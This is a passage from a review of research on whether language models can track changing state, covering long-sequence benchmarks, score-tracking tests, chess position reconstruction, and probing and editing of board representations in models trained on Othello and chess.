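The sequences have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and between 8 and 64,000 assignments, with a median of 49. Since a swap takes three assignments, the longest sequences can hold about 21,000 swaps. The general versions with two or four variables are still soluble, since the extra difficulty of permutations begins at five objects. Each problem has one correct final state and four wrong ones to choose from, so random guessing scores 20%.

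### Results for Olmo 3 and smaller models

The benchmark's designers tested two of Ai2's own models, each with 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is an ordinary transformer, and Olmo 3 Hybrid combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, the recurrent design that in theory can solve all four levels. They also pretrained smaller models on the same general data: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid with 275 million parameters each, and a hybrid with 2.7 billion. None of these models was trained on StateBench. They were pretrained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, then trained on texts of up to 64,000, and tested on texts of up to 128,000.

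On r-trivial problems, every model did well except the 275-million-parameter transformer, which fell to chance on texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Aperiodic problems were harder. The 7B models got about 90%, and every model lost some accuracy within the first 8,000 tokens and noticeably more after that. Only a few models, including the small Gated DeltaNet, kept about 50% accuracy beyond 64,000 tokens, and none did better.

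On general problems, every model scored at chance at every length, even the shortest. The theoretical limits on transformers are unlikely to explain this, because a short sequence needs only a few sequential steps, and Olmo 3 Hybrid, whose recurrent layers escape those limits, also failed. Small Gated DeltaNets trained from scratch on StateBench did learn general problems at the lengths they were trained on, which suggests that the pretrained models lacked suitable training rather than a suitable architecture. However, general problems include instructions to copy one variable to another, which the easier versions don't, so some failures could come from misinterpreting these instructions rather than from losing track of the values.

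### Results for frontier models

The commercial models tested were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all from September 2026. They did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems. On soluble and general problems, their accuracy fell with length and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. That range corresponds very roughly to a few hundred to ten thousand assignments, depending on the format and the amount of filler text. Chance was close to zero because these models had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options.

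This is far beyond what Llama 3 70B could do in 2024, but it's unclear what it measures. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies how much the models could reason before answering, how long their output could be or whether they could run code. Any of these models could presumably write a short program that carries out the assignments, which would make the task easy at any length. Without code, a model that reasons in text could write down the new value after each update, but thousands of updates take tens of thousands of tokens, and an output limit could cut it off. The results are therefore best treated as a description of how these four models performed under unknown conditions, not as a measure of how far a model can track state internally.

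StateBench also left out some models that were already available. One was GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 4 September according to PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), a leaderboard for tax and benefit calculations. Astra costs nearly five times as much per household on that leaderboard as GPT-6 Sol. StateBench didn't include Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are also on the leaderboard, or any model released after September.

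*When Context Changes* (2026), a smaller experiment from the same month, tested models on long histories of operations that reorder objects. Only committed production operations count, so the model has to ignore sandbox runs and aborted attempts. The Claude models in the study could think before answering and produce up to 128,000 tokens, but had no tools. In two sets of runs with frontier reasoning models, accuracy was 22.5% and 45.0% on the full histories, and 100% in both sets when the prompt supplied the current state instead. Of the 40 attempts in the better set, 18 produced the right answer, 13 produced a wrong one and 9 produced none, so running out of room or otherwise failing to finish explains some of the errors but not all of them.

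### Where long written solutions go wrong

*Debugging code world models* (2026) suggests that at least one model that writes down every intermediate state makes errors in long solutions for a reason other than applying updates incorrectly. A code world model is a language model trained on records of running programs to predict the values of the variables after each command, so it has had more practice at tracking state than an ordinary pretrained model.

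The experiment used permutations of five objects, with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. At each step, the model wrote out the next command and the full resulting state. Its accuracy on the final state collapsed beyond 64 steps, and most of the failures began when it wrote down a wrong command, such as a swap that wasn't in the program. Every later state was then wrong, even if the model applied all the remaining commands correctly. When the researchers supplied the right commands and the model had to work out only the states, accuracy at 128 steps was 90%.

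For this model, then, finding the next instruction in a long text was harder than carrying it out. If each of the 128 steps had an independent chance of failure and no mistake cancelled another, the 90% overall accuracy would imply about 99.9% accuracy per step. At the same rate, a model would be right only about 44% of the time after 1,000 steps. Even models that make very few mistakes would therefore show the kind of decline that StateBench found.

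### Tracking scores without written steps

StateBench's frontier results don't show what models can do when they can't write out intermediate steps. Hou and colleagues designed WMIP to test this. The name refers to working memory, the human ability to hold information in mind while updating it. In a typical problem, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol then gives 2 points to Leo, Leo loses 2, and Leo loses 3. The model has to give Leo's final total, which is 12. The prompt includes an instruction to respond only with the final number, and the output stops after 16 tokens. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly one whole number and that number is right.

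The experiment covered 18 models, from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using prompting alone and no reasoning mode. Every model answered the same 60 core problems, which had three, five or seven updates, and 140 longer ones with up to 100 updates. A redraw rule excluded problems in which the person asked about ended with their starting score, so copying that score never gave the right answer.

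The models solved 84.9% of problems with a single step of arithmetic and 31.7% of the core problems. Accuracy fell from 44.4% at three updates to 0.8% at 100, and no model solved more than two of 20 problems at any length from 50 updates up. GPT-5.2 did best at short lengths, solving 56 of the 60 core problems, but it solved only 21 of the 140 longer ones.

Part of the decline might come from the length of the text, since more updates mean more sentences to search. A separate set of questions helps rule out length as the only cause. Each text had nine places for updates, three of which changed the score of the person being asked about. The model had to report that score after the first, second or third change, with the same text each time. Average accuracy still fell, from 53.3% after the first change to 36.4% after the second and 30.0% after the third.

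In another control, all the updates applied to other people's scores, so the correct answers were the starting scores. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 such questions right, but only 4 of 60 when the scores had changed. It could find a number in the text and got all 90 single additions right, yet it mostly failed to combine the two skills. Smaller models had trouble even with the control. When the question was about one person, the nine models that ran on the researchers' own hardware gave 95 answers in the right format, and 86 were wrong even though that person's score had not changed. This resembles the invented updates that Yang and Ettinger saw in ChatGPT.

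These problems are much easier than swaps. The final score is the starting score plus all the gains and minus all the losses, in any order, so a model can find the relevant numbers and add them up without tracking the intermediate scores. In StateBench's terms this is counting, which a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do in theory. WMIP therefore tests the accumulation of updates but not their order, and the difficulty of permutations can't explain its low scores. Addition doesn't seem to be the whole problem either. According to Hou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that the strongest models could add more than ten numbers in a list without writing steps. Unlike a list with one running total, WMIP also requires the model to work out which changes apply to whom.

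The models were much better at plain assignment. They got 90.0% right on problems that gave people new colours, locations or statuses, again with three to seven updates. The comparison with 31.7% is imperfect because one task asks for a word and the other for a number, but here, as in Lights and StateBench, pretrained models found the latest value of something far more reliably than they worked out a value from several earlier ones.

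### How answer rules, wording and format change the scores

Scores on the same 60 core problems also depended on the rules for answering. Hou and colleagues raised the response limit from 16 tokens to 512 and ran the problems twice more, first with the original prompt and then with an instruction to think step by step and put the answer on the last line. Both times, they scored the last number in the response, so that a model could mention other numbers before its answer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 60.

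| Model | Original prompt, 16 tokens | Original prompt, 512 tokens | Written steps, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 51 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Falcon3 3B | 2 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| All 18 models | 31.7% | 50.9% | 88.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on problems with three updates because all 60 of its answers ran into the 16-token limit. With a higher limit, it got every problem right. It had apparently started to write out its work despite the instruction to give only a number. As a result, it looks far worse than Llama 3.3 70B under the 16-token limit and far better under the higher one. We can't tell from either comparison which model is better at tracking scores internally, because only Llama was answering without steps.

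The effect of written steps is easier to isolate in GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, because almost none of their core answers hit the output limit. Raising the limit alone hardly helped these models, while writing out steps raised all three scores to 60. Truncation also can't explain why accuracy collapsed on long sequences. At 100 updates, 329 of the 360 answers contained exactly one number, and 326 of those numbers were wrong. The overall rise from 31.7% to 88.0% is harder to interpret because it combines a higher limit, a new instruction and more lenient scoring. Most of the rise came with the new instruction, which added 400 correct answers, compared with 195 for the higher limit.

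Small changes in wording had large effects. With the limit still at 16 tokens, a slightly different prompt and a new system message describing the model as a precise arithmetic assistant raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 14 to 52 and the overall score from 31.7% to 39.8%, although five models got worse. Hou and colleagues also wrote another 30 problems in five styles, including formal, casual and minimal. Sonnet 4.5 got none of them right in the original style and 27 in the casual one. The ranking of the models also changed with the style, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between styles.

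StateBench varies the setting of the problem as well as its phrasing. It presents each sequence in six formats with identical underlying updates: integer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and a format borrowed from RULER, an earlier test of long-context recall. A spreadsheet problem contains lines such as "Enter 8 in cell A1." The RULER version assigns "special magic numbers" to words and scatters them through an unrelated essay.

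The pretrained models did much better with the RULER format than with the spreadsheet format. On r-trivial problems, small models were almost perfect with RULER and close to chance with the spreadsheet. These problems require only recalling a variable's first value, so the failures aren't caused by difficulty tracking changes. Perhaps the magic numbers resemble something in the training data, or perhaps the terse spreadsheet commands don't specify the task clearly enough for a small model. The format also mattered for the 7B models, which handled longer sequences with RULER.

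For this reason, the StateBench scores of Olmo 3 and the smaller models are each model's best across the six formats. This is generous, and a user whose problem looks like a spreadsheet should expect less than the 90% that the 7B models reached on aperiodic problems. Reporting the best score also makes the failure at the general level more convincing, because the highest of six noisy scores tends to be above chance, and the models still scored at chance.

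## Can language models work out a chess position from the list of moves?

Chess is a convenient test of state tracking because the record of a game lists the moves but not the positions. Every game starts from the same arrangement of 32 pieces, and the rules fix what each move changes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that any legal sequence of moves therefore leads to a single position. A short program can replay the moves and check every square of a model's answer. There are also millions of real games, many of them online, so a pretrained model has probably seen many lists of moves. This exposure helps it understand the question, but may also let it get some answers right by recalling common games.

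### Writing down moves and positions

Researchers mostly write moves in one of two ways. UCI (Universal Chess Interface) notation gives the square a piece leaves, then the square it reaches. Columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8, so "f1b5" moves whatever is on f1 to b5. Standard algebraic notation (SAN) names the kind of piece and usually only its destination, so the same move is "Bb5" if the piece is a bishop. Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for whole games, uses SAN and dates from rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994).

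Notation affects the difficulty. A SAN move names the piece, so the last mention of a knight often shows where a knight is now. Because a UCI move doesn't name the piece, working out what is on b5 requires tracing the piece back through its earlier moves to its starting square. This is like the version of the boxes test in which people move the contents of a box without naming them.

Positions have their own notation, FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), which fits on one line. Suppose that a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, or 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 in PGN. The resulting position is:

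```
r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4
```

The slashes separate the rows, from row 8 at the top down to row 1. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. Row 3, "5N2", has five empty squares, a white knight (N) on f3 and two more empty squares. The rest of the line records that White moves next, that both players can still castle on either side, that no en passant capture (a special pawn capture) is available, that the last move was a pawn move or a capture, and that move 4 comes next. The chess site Lichess notes that FEN leaves out the earlier positions, which matter for draws by repetition.

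Some of this state is not visible on the board. A player whose king has moved forward and back can no longer castle, even if every piece is where it was before.

### Early work: models trained on chess

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers from scratch on UCI games, using the 12-layer design of GPT-2, an early language model. To test whether a model tracked the position, they gave it the moves so far followed by a starting square, and took its next token as the predicted destination of the piece on that square. After the six moves above, the prompt "f1" has five legal answers: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. The piece on f1 is a bishop, which can't move sideways, so the answer "g1" would suggest that the model hasn't tracked which piece is there.

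This test mixes knowledge of the position with knowledge of what players like to do. A more direct test used other models, trained on games in which some moves also included the letter of the piece. Given a prompt such as "N", these models could name a square with a knight on it. Both tests used 1,000 unseen games that had already lasted between 51 and 100 moves, and covered only pieces other than pawns. The table gives the percentage of legal answers.

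| Games in training | Where can this piece go? (the piece moved next) | The same, for another piece | Where is this kind of piece? (the kind moved next) | The same, for another kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

A transformer trained on enough games can learn to locate pieces almost perfectly from moves alone. It was less accurate at predicting where a piece could move, especially if the player hadn't chosen to move that piece. Such pieces often have legal moves but no sensible ones, and the model had trained only on moves that players chose.

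More training data reduced some types of error more than others. With 15,000 training games, 168 of the 1,000 answers about the piece moved next were impossible for that kind of piece, compared with only one with 200,000 games. Moves through an obstructing piece fell by a smaller proportion, from 48 to 10, as did moves that left the player's own king in check, from 40 to 12. To identify the piece on one square, a model has to follow one piece's history, but to tell whether a path is clear, it needs the positions of several pieces. Some of the remaining errors could also come from not having fully learned the rules about obstruction and check.

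General-purpose models did very badly at first. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, took RedPajama-3B, a pretrained model with about 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on chess games, books, blogs and forum posts. They compared it with the original RedPajama and with LLaMA 7B, both prompted without chess training. One test, from the BIG-bench collection, again asks for a legal destination from a given starting square:

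| Games | LLaMA 7B | RedPajama 3B | ChessGPT (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, short | 29.5% | 23.2% | 99.5% |
| Real, medium | 39.3% | 38.2% | 97.7% |
| Real, long | 53.0% | 51.9% | 98.1% |
| Synthetic, short | 31.3% | 24.9% | 94.2% |
| Synthetic, medium | 39.9% | 37.7% | 94.6% |
| Synthetic, long | 45.8% | 42.2% | 92.8% |

The pretrained models got better as the games got longer, whereas we'd expect them to get worse if they were tracking the position but gradually losing track of it. Either of two things could explain the improvement without any tracking. Pieces usually have more room later in a game, so a guess is more likely to be legal, and a longer list gives more examples of what moves look like.

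Feng and colleagues also asked for the whole position in FEN and scored each answer's similarity to the correct line, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. ChessGPT scored between 86% and 97%, while the two pretrained models, LLaMA and RedPajama, stayed below 10%. A model that always wrote down the starting position would score well over half on the example above, so these two were probably not writing FEN at all most of the time, and their scores are little evidence of how well they track the position. ChessGPT's training data included exercises in turning moves into FEN, so its score shows that fine-tuning can teach the task, but not that RedPajama could do it beforehand.

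### Tests of general-purpose models

By 2025, general-purpose models could at least write a plausible position. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, on 10,000 real games from Lichess. They split the games into five groups of 2,000 and cut off the games in each group at a set length, from 5 to 50 moves. GPT-4o received the moves in PGN and had to produce the FEN.

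They wanted a better measure than the number of correct squares or characters. A board that is right except for a missing king has 63 of its 64 squares correct, but it isn't a usable chess position. So they compare positions by the moves that they allow. Starting from the predicted position, they choose a legal move at random, then a legal reply, and so on for four moves, and check whether the same four moves are legal from the true position. If S is the true position and S̃ the predicted one, the score is

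p_4 = the probability that four random legal moves from S̃ are also legal from S

Suppose GPT-4o had missed Black's h7h6 in the example and left the pawn on h7. Every white move from the predicted position would still be legal in the true one, but the sequence would fail if Black's random reply were h7h5, because the real pawn is on h6. When a prediction is badly wrong, complete sequences hardly ever pass, so the researchers estimate the share that survives each additional move and multiply the shares together.

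GPT-4o's average score fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves to 0.015 after 50. Each sequence of four moves fails at its first illegal move. If all four were equally likely to be legal, a score of 0.6 would mean that each move had about an 88% chance of being legal, and 0.015 would mean about 35%. On that assumption, roughly two out of three moves that were legal on GPT-4o's board after 50 moves were illegal in the real game. Random boards scored about 0.0008 even after five moves.

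Harang and colleagues also write that the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one, but they give no figures by length. This is hard to reconcile with the four-move score of 0.015. If nearly every first move were legal, each of the next three would have to be legal only about a quarter of the time to produce that score. The four-move result is better documented.

The measure can also penalize a missing piece less than a misplaced one, because it tests only moves available on the predicted board. A companion measure starts from the true position instead, but the main results don't include it or the percentage of positions that GPT-4o got entirely right. Harang and colleagues acknowledge that wording the prompt differently, or asking the model to write out its steps, could change the results considerably.

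Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (May 2025) sets the same task but requires an exact match with the correct FEN. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) reports that PGN2FEN exposed failures on long games. ChessQA's own benchmark tests many kinds of chess knowledge, and three of its 50 tasks are about state tracking. The model gets a starting position in FEN and then 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 moves in UCI, and has to write the final FEN. The positions come from the middle of games as well as the opening, so a model can't rely on knowing where the pieces stand at the start of a game.

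ChessQA's published results don't include a separate score for state tracking, but the score for a broader category sets a lower limit. The three state-tracking tasks belong to a category of 11 tasks and 1,100 questions about the rules and the board. GPT-5 with thinking switched on got 97% of that category right, with only exact matches counted as correct. If each task has 100 questions, GPT-5 must have got at least 87% of the state-tracking questions right, even if all its mistakes were in those three tasks.

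GPT-5's result looks far better than GPT-4o's, but the tests are very different. Fifteen UCI moves are only seven or eight per player, while GPT-4o had to follow up to 50. GPT-5 had no tools, but it could generate up to 32,000 tokens per question and averaged about 9,000 across the benchmark, which left plenty of room for written steps. The result is good evidence that a reasoning model can follow a short series of moves with the help of written steps, but it doesn't show what the model could do without them.

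Some of the remaining mistakes came from misreading the board, not from failing to update it. GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece, even when the question supplied the position in FEN. Scores across the benchmark improved when Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt. FEN is awkward for a language model because it doesn't name the squares, so finding the piece on f3 means counting through digits and letters. Any test that requires answers in FEN will therefore count some formatting and counting errors as tracking failures.

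The closest test of a current model is *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), which gave GPT-6 Astra a final position and asked for moves that could have led to it. Most of the 12 tasks require a complete game of an exact length, and the others require only the last moves. With two attempts at each task, Astra produced the right final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and in 6 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope chose most of the tasks partly because the model had failed them in earlier runs, so these numbers aren't an estimate of its general ability. The task is also much harder than working out a position from its moves, because a position can have an enormous number of possible histories, and even a model that tracked moves perfectly would have to search through them.

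One mistake does concern tracking. Astra found a legal game of 47 single moves and argued that the required game of 45 couldn't exist, because a pawn on g6 would block the bishop's route from e8 to h5. In a valid solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives. Astra treated the route as blocked for the whole game, when it is blocked only while the pawn is on g6. Astra could run code during this attempt.

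### Playing well is not the same as knowing the position

Many more people have tested how well language models play chess than whether they track where the pieces are. A model can often produce a good move without working out the position, so good play doesn't by itself show that it tracks the pieces. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, millions of recorded games continue with Bb5, so a model that has memorised which moves tend to follow which will often produce it. Later in the game, castling or recapturing on the last square mentioned is often legal and sometimes good.

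A model can also have the exact position and still play badly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play complete games in which they could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves at every turn. The models received no record of earlier moves, so they didn't need to track anything. In the first round, against an opponent that chose its moves at random, reasoning models won 45.4% of games on average and the others won 0.7%. GPT-4o won 3.3% and drew 90%. Non-reasoning models lost mostly by failing to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly submitting invalid moves, rather than by checkmate.

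The strongest model they tested against a proper chess program, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, reached about 758 on Elo, the standard scale of playing strength. That is only slightly above the chess.com average. Models have improved since then. Pricope cites an October 2026 leaderboard, ChessBench, that rates GPT-6 Astra at 1531 or 1745, depending on its reasoning effort. The two scales may not match, but the new ratings are those of a decent club player. It's hard to play whole games at that level without a fairly accurate idea of the position. However, if the prompt includes the board, Astra doesn't have to work out the position from the moves, so the rating alone doesn't show that it can.

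Even GPT-5 is much better at answering questions about the rules and the board than at judging which side is better and by how much. In ChessQA, it got 97% of the first kind of question right but only 40% of the second, where guessing would give 20%.

### Human games and random games

The worry about common games applies to position tests too. Players tend to castle early, develop their knights to the same few squares and keep their kings behind pawns, so a model could guess part of the board from these patterns without tracking the moves. One way to check is to test it on games in which both sides choose legal moves at random, where the patterns no longer help.

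In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) ran this check on small models that they trained from scratch on 10 million Lichess games. Unlike Toshniwal's models, these were trained directly to predict the position after every move. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 parts are right: the 64 squares and 11 labels for castling rights, move counters and the other information in a FEN. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet).

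Walker and Lyons used three sets of 10,000 test games. The human games averaged 69 single moves, and the random games averaged 328 because random players take a long time to finish. The third set consisted of the random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the percentage of positions each model got exactly right, by approximate number of parameters.

| Test games | Model | 3 million | 8 million | 18 million | 40 million |
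|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Transformer | 26.7 | 74.4 | 99.9 | 99.96 |
| | SLiCE | 41.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 99.95 |
| | Mamba-3 | 52.0 | 98.1 | 99.9 | 99.99 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 49.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.96 |
| Random, cut to human lengths | Transformer | 12.4 | 39.1 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| | SLiCE | 19.4 | 74.7 | 94.4 | 96.6 |
| | Mamba-3 | 26.5 | 81.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 23.7 | 88.4 | 98.1 | 98.7 |
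| Random, full length | Transformer | 2.6 | 8.6 | 59.5 | 72.9 |
| | SLiCE | 4.1 | 33.2 | 70.9 | 73.5 |
| | Mamba-3 | 5.7 | 33.3 | 68.8 | 81.1 |
| | Gated DeltaNet | 5.1 | 36.2 | 56.9 | 61.2 |

At 18 million parameters, all four designs are almost perfect on human games, but this doesn't show that they have mastered the rules. Their accuracy differs on random games of the same length. The largest transformer gets 0.04% of positions wrong in human games and 2.6% in random ones, about 65 times as many. It follows 99.6% of the human games without error, but only 76.6% of the random ones.

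Walker and Lyons ruled out two simple explanations for the gap, unfamiliar moves in the random games and memorised positions in the human ones. All 1,968 moves that occur in the random games also occur in the training data. And although 17% of the move sequences in the human test had appeared in training, the largest models were just as accurate on the rest. Something looser seems to help these models, such as the typical patterns of human play. But it can't be the main source of their ability, since they also get the great majority of positions right in random games of normal length.

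In full-length random games, the largest transformer got over 99.9% of positions completely right in the first 20 moves, 80% around move 170, 38% around move 330 and almost none after move 400. Even after 500 moves, though, it got more than 93% of the individual labels right. The decline comes partly from losing track of pieces and partly from errors in the move counters. Gated DeltaNet, for example, had the whole board right 87% of the time but both counters right only 66% of the time, probably because few human games are long enough to teach a model such high numbers.

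At small sizes, recurrent models are clearly ahead of the transformer, as the theory would suggest. The extra freedom that lets Gated DeltaNet swap two stored values (β up to 2) also helped. On random games of human length, it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points at 8 million parameters, but it made almost no difference at 40 million. The transformer nearly catches up on human games with only four layers, at 18 million parameters. It can't be applying 69 moves one layer at a time, so it must process many of them in parallel. Chess makes this easier than a long series of cup swaps, because 69 moves shared among 32 pieces come to about two each, and most pieces have short histories. (Whether models trained on games hold a picture of the board internally is the subject of the next section.)

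These models are tiny and had far more direct training on positions than any general-purpose model, so we can't infer from their accuracy what GPT-4o or GPT-5 can do. The gap between human and random games is still a useful warning for tests of pretrained models. ChessGPT scored three to five points lower on the synthetic games in BIG-bench. Harang and colleagues used only real games, so GPT-4o's score after five moves may partly reflect familiarity with common openings, whose positions appear all over the web. By move 50 nearly every game is new, so memory of particular games can no longer help much.

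## Do models trained on game moves represent the board internally?

A model that predicts legal moves might work out the board position or rely on regularities in lists of moves. Its predictions alone can't show which, so researchers have looked for the position in its hidden representations. Most have studied small transformers trained from scratch on a single game. The best-known experiments use Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but is still hard to follow from the moves alone.

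Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The record of a game lists only the squares where new discs land.

Suppose that Black opens on D3. This traps the white disc on D4, which turns black. White replies on C3 and traps the same disc, which turns white again. The middle of the board now looks like this:

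```
    B C D E F
2   . . . . .
3   . W B . .
4   . . W B .
5   . . B W .
6   . . . . .
```

The Othello game record "D3 C3" doesn't mention D4, although the disc there has changed colour twice. The empty squares are easy to find, because a square outside the centre stays empty until it appears in the record. Colours are hard to track because each change depends on the colours of other discs at that moment.

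### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. (Kenneth Li, the first author, is not the Li of the permutation study.) The input consisted only of move sequences, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, and nothing in it indicated that the squares form a grid. The researchers trained one version on about 110,000 games between strong human players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

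On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate of the model trained on random games, because it was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible first moves.

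Checking only the model's top prediction overstates how well it follows the rules, though. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the model generate 1,000 whole games by sampling from its predictions, and 115 of them contained an illegal move, a rate of about 0.2% per move. A model whose top prediction is nearly always legal can still give illegal moves a little probability, and the chance of sampling one adds up over 58 moves.

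### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and more powerful two-layer ones. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind reached at any layer of the model.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

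The untrained network is an important control because a probe can get three quarters of the squares right without the model having learned anything. About half of the squares are empty on average, and some information about the moves survives even in a network with random weights. Two-layer probes did far better on the trained models, with error rates of 1.7% (about one wrong square per board) and 9.4% (about six).

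Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels, not, as it had seemed, because the model stored the board in a complicated form. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy on the random-games model, while linear probes for black and white never got above 75% in the same tests.

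A linear probe failed on the old black/white labels because a disc's color depends on the product of two features. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let b be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when m × b = 1. A linear probe can only check whether a weighted sum u·m + v·b + w is positive. For black discs, this requires both u + v + w > 0 and −u − v + w > 0, and adding the two shows that w must be positive. For white discs, it requires u − v + w < 0 and −u + v + w < 0, so w must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions. A two-layer probe can compute the product, so part of the computation was happening in the probe rather than in the model.

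A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%, which would explain the 75%. The "mine" and "yours" coding is natural for predicting moves because the rules are the same for both players.

The board representation also seems to use a common format for the squares rather than 64 unrelated entries. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) introduced probes that treat the square and its contents as separate concepts. Cao and colleagues trained one that had 42% fewer parameters than the ordinary linear probes but was almost as accurate (99.2% versus 99.4%).

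### Changing the represented board

To test whether the model uses its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same but edited the hidden representations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then checked the model's next-move predictions.

In the example above, Black can legally play B3, C4, E6 or F5. If the disc on D4 were black, C4 would no longer trap anything, but B2 and F6 would become legal. After the edit, a model that uses its board representation should stop predicting C4 and start predicting B2 and F6.

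This is close to what happened. The researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's top N predictions, counting both the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included. The average number of errors per case was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of cases, where no legal game can reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned which moves usually follow such boards, since they never occur.

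Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction from their linear probe to the hidden representation at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. These edits are more specific than activation patching, which replaces whole vectors.

The edits usually have to cover several layers, because after a change at one layer, the next often partly restores the original colour, presumably because it still has access to unedited information about the moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the hidden representations to scratch paper, with several layers writing parts of the board while others already read from it.

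### Chess pieces and playing strength

The Othello edits worked well only on the model trained on random games, which left open whether training on human games could produce a usable board representation. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello model trained on championship games had too little data. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, from scratch on 16 million human chess games. They read the games one character at a time and made legal moves more than 99.5% of the time.

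Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. They were right on 99.1% of squares in the smaller model and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Karvonen then edited the model's internal representation of the board to remove a piece the model was about to move, again without changing the list of moves. The table shows how often the model's next moves were legal.

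| Model | Legal without the piece, no edit | Legal without the piece, after the edit | Legal on the real board, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

Much of the improvement comes from the model no longer proposing moves for the missing piece, which is a fairly easy test. But the difference between the last two columns shows that at least 6.6% of the larger model's moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a move to the square it had left. The edits were also imprecise and made the represented positions of other pieces less distinct.

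The models also learned something about the players' skill. A probe on the larger model distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model. Skill helps predict human moves, although it isn't part of the game state.

Karvonen computed the average difference between the model's hidden representations of strong and weak players' games, then added this difference to the hidden representations while the model played against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. The larger model's score rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games starting from positions reached by 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games starting from the normal position. The model had probably treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted weak moves to match, since the probe classified 99.4% of the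 games with random openings as low-skill.

### Do different routes to a position count as the same?

In Othello, different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and whatever is legal after one list is then legal after the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a test on this fact. They treat a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its moves a probability above 1%. There are three scores:

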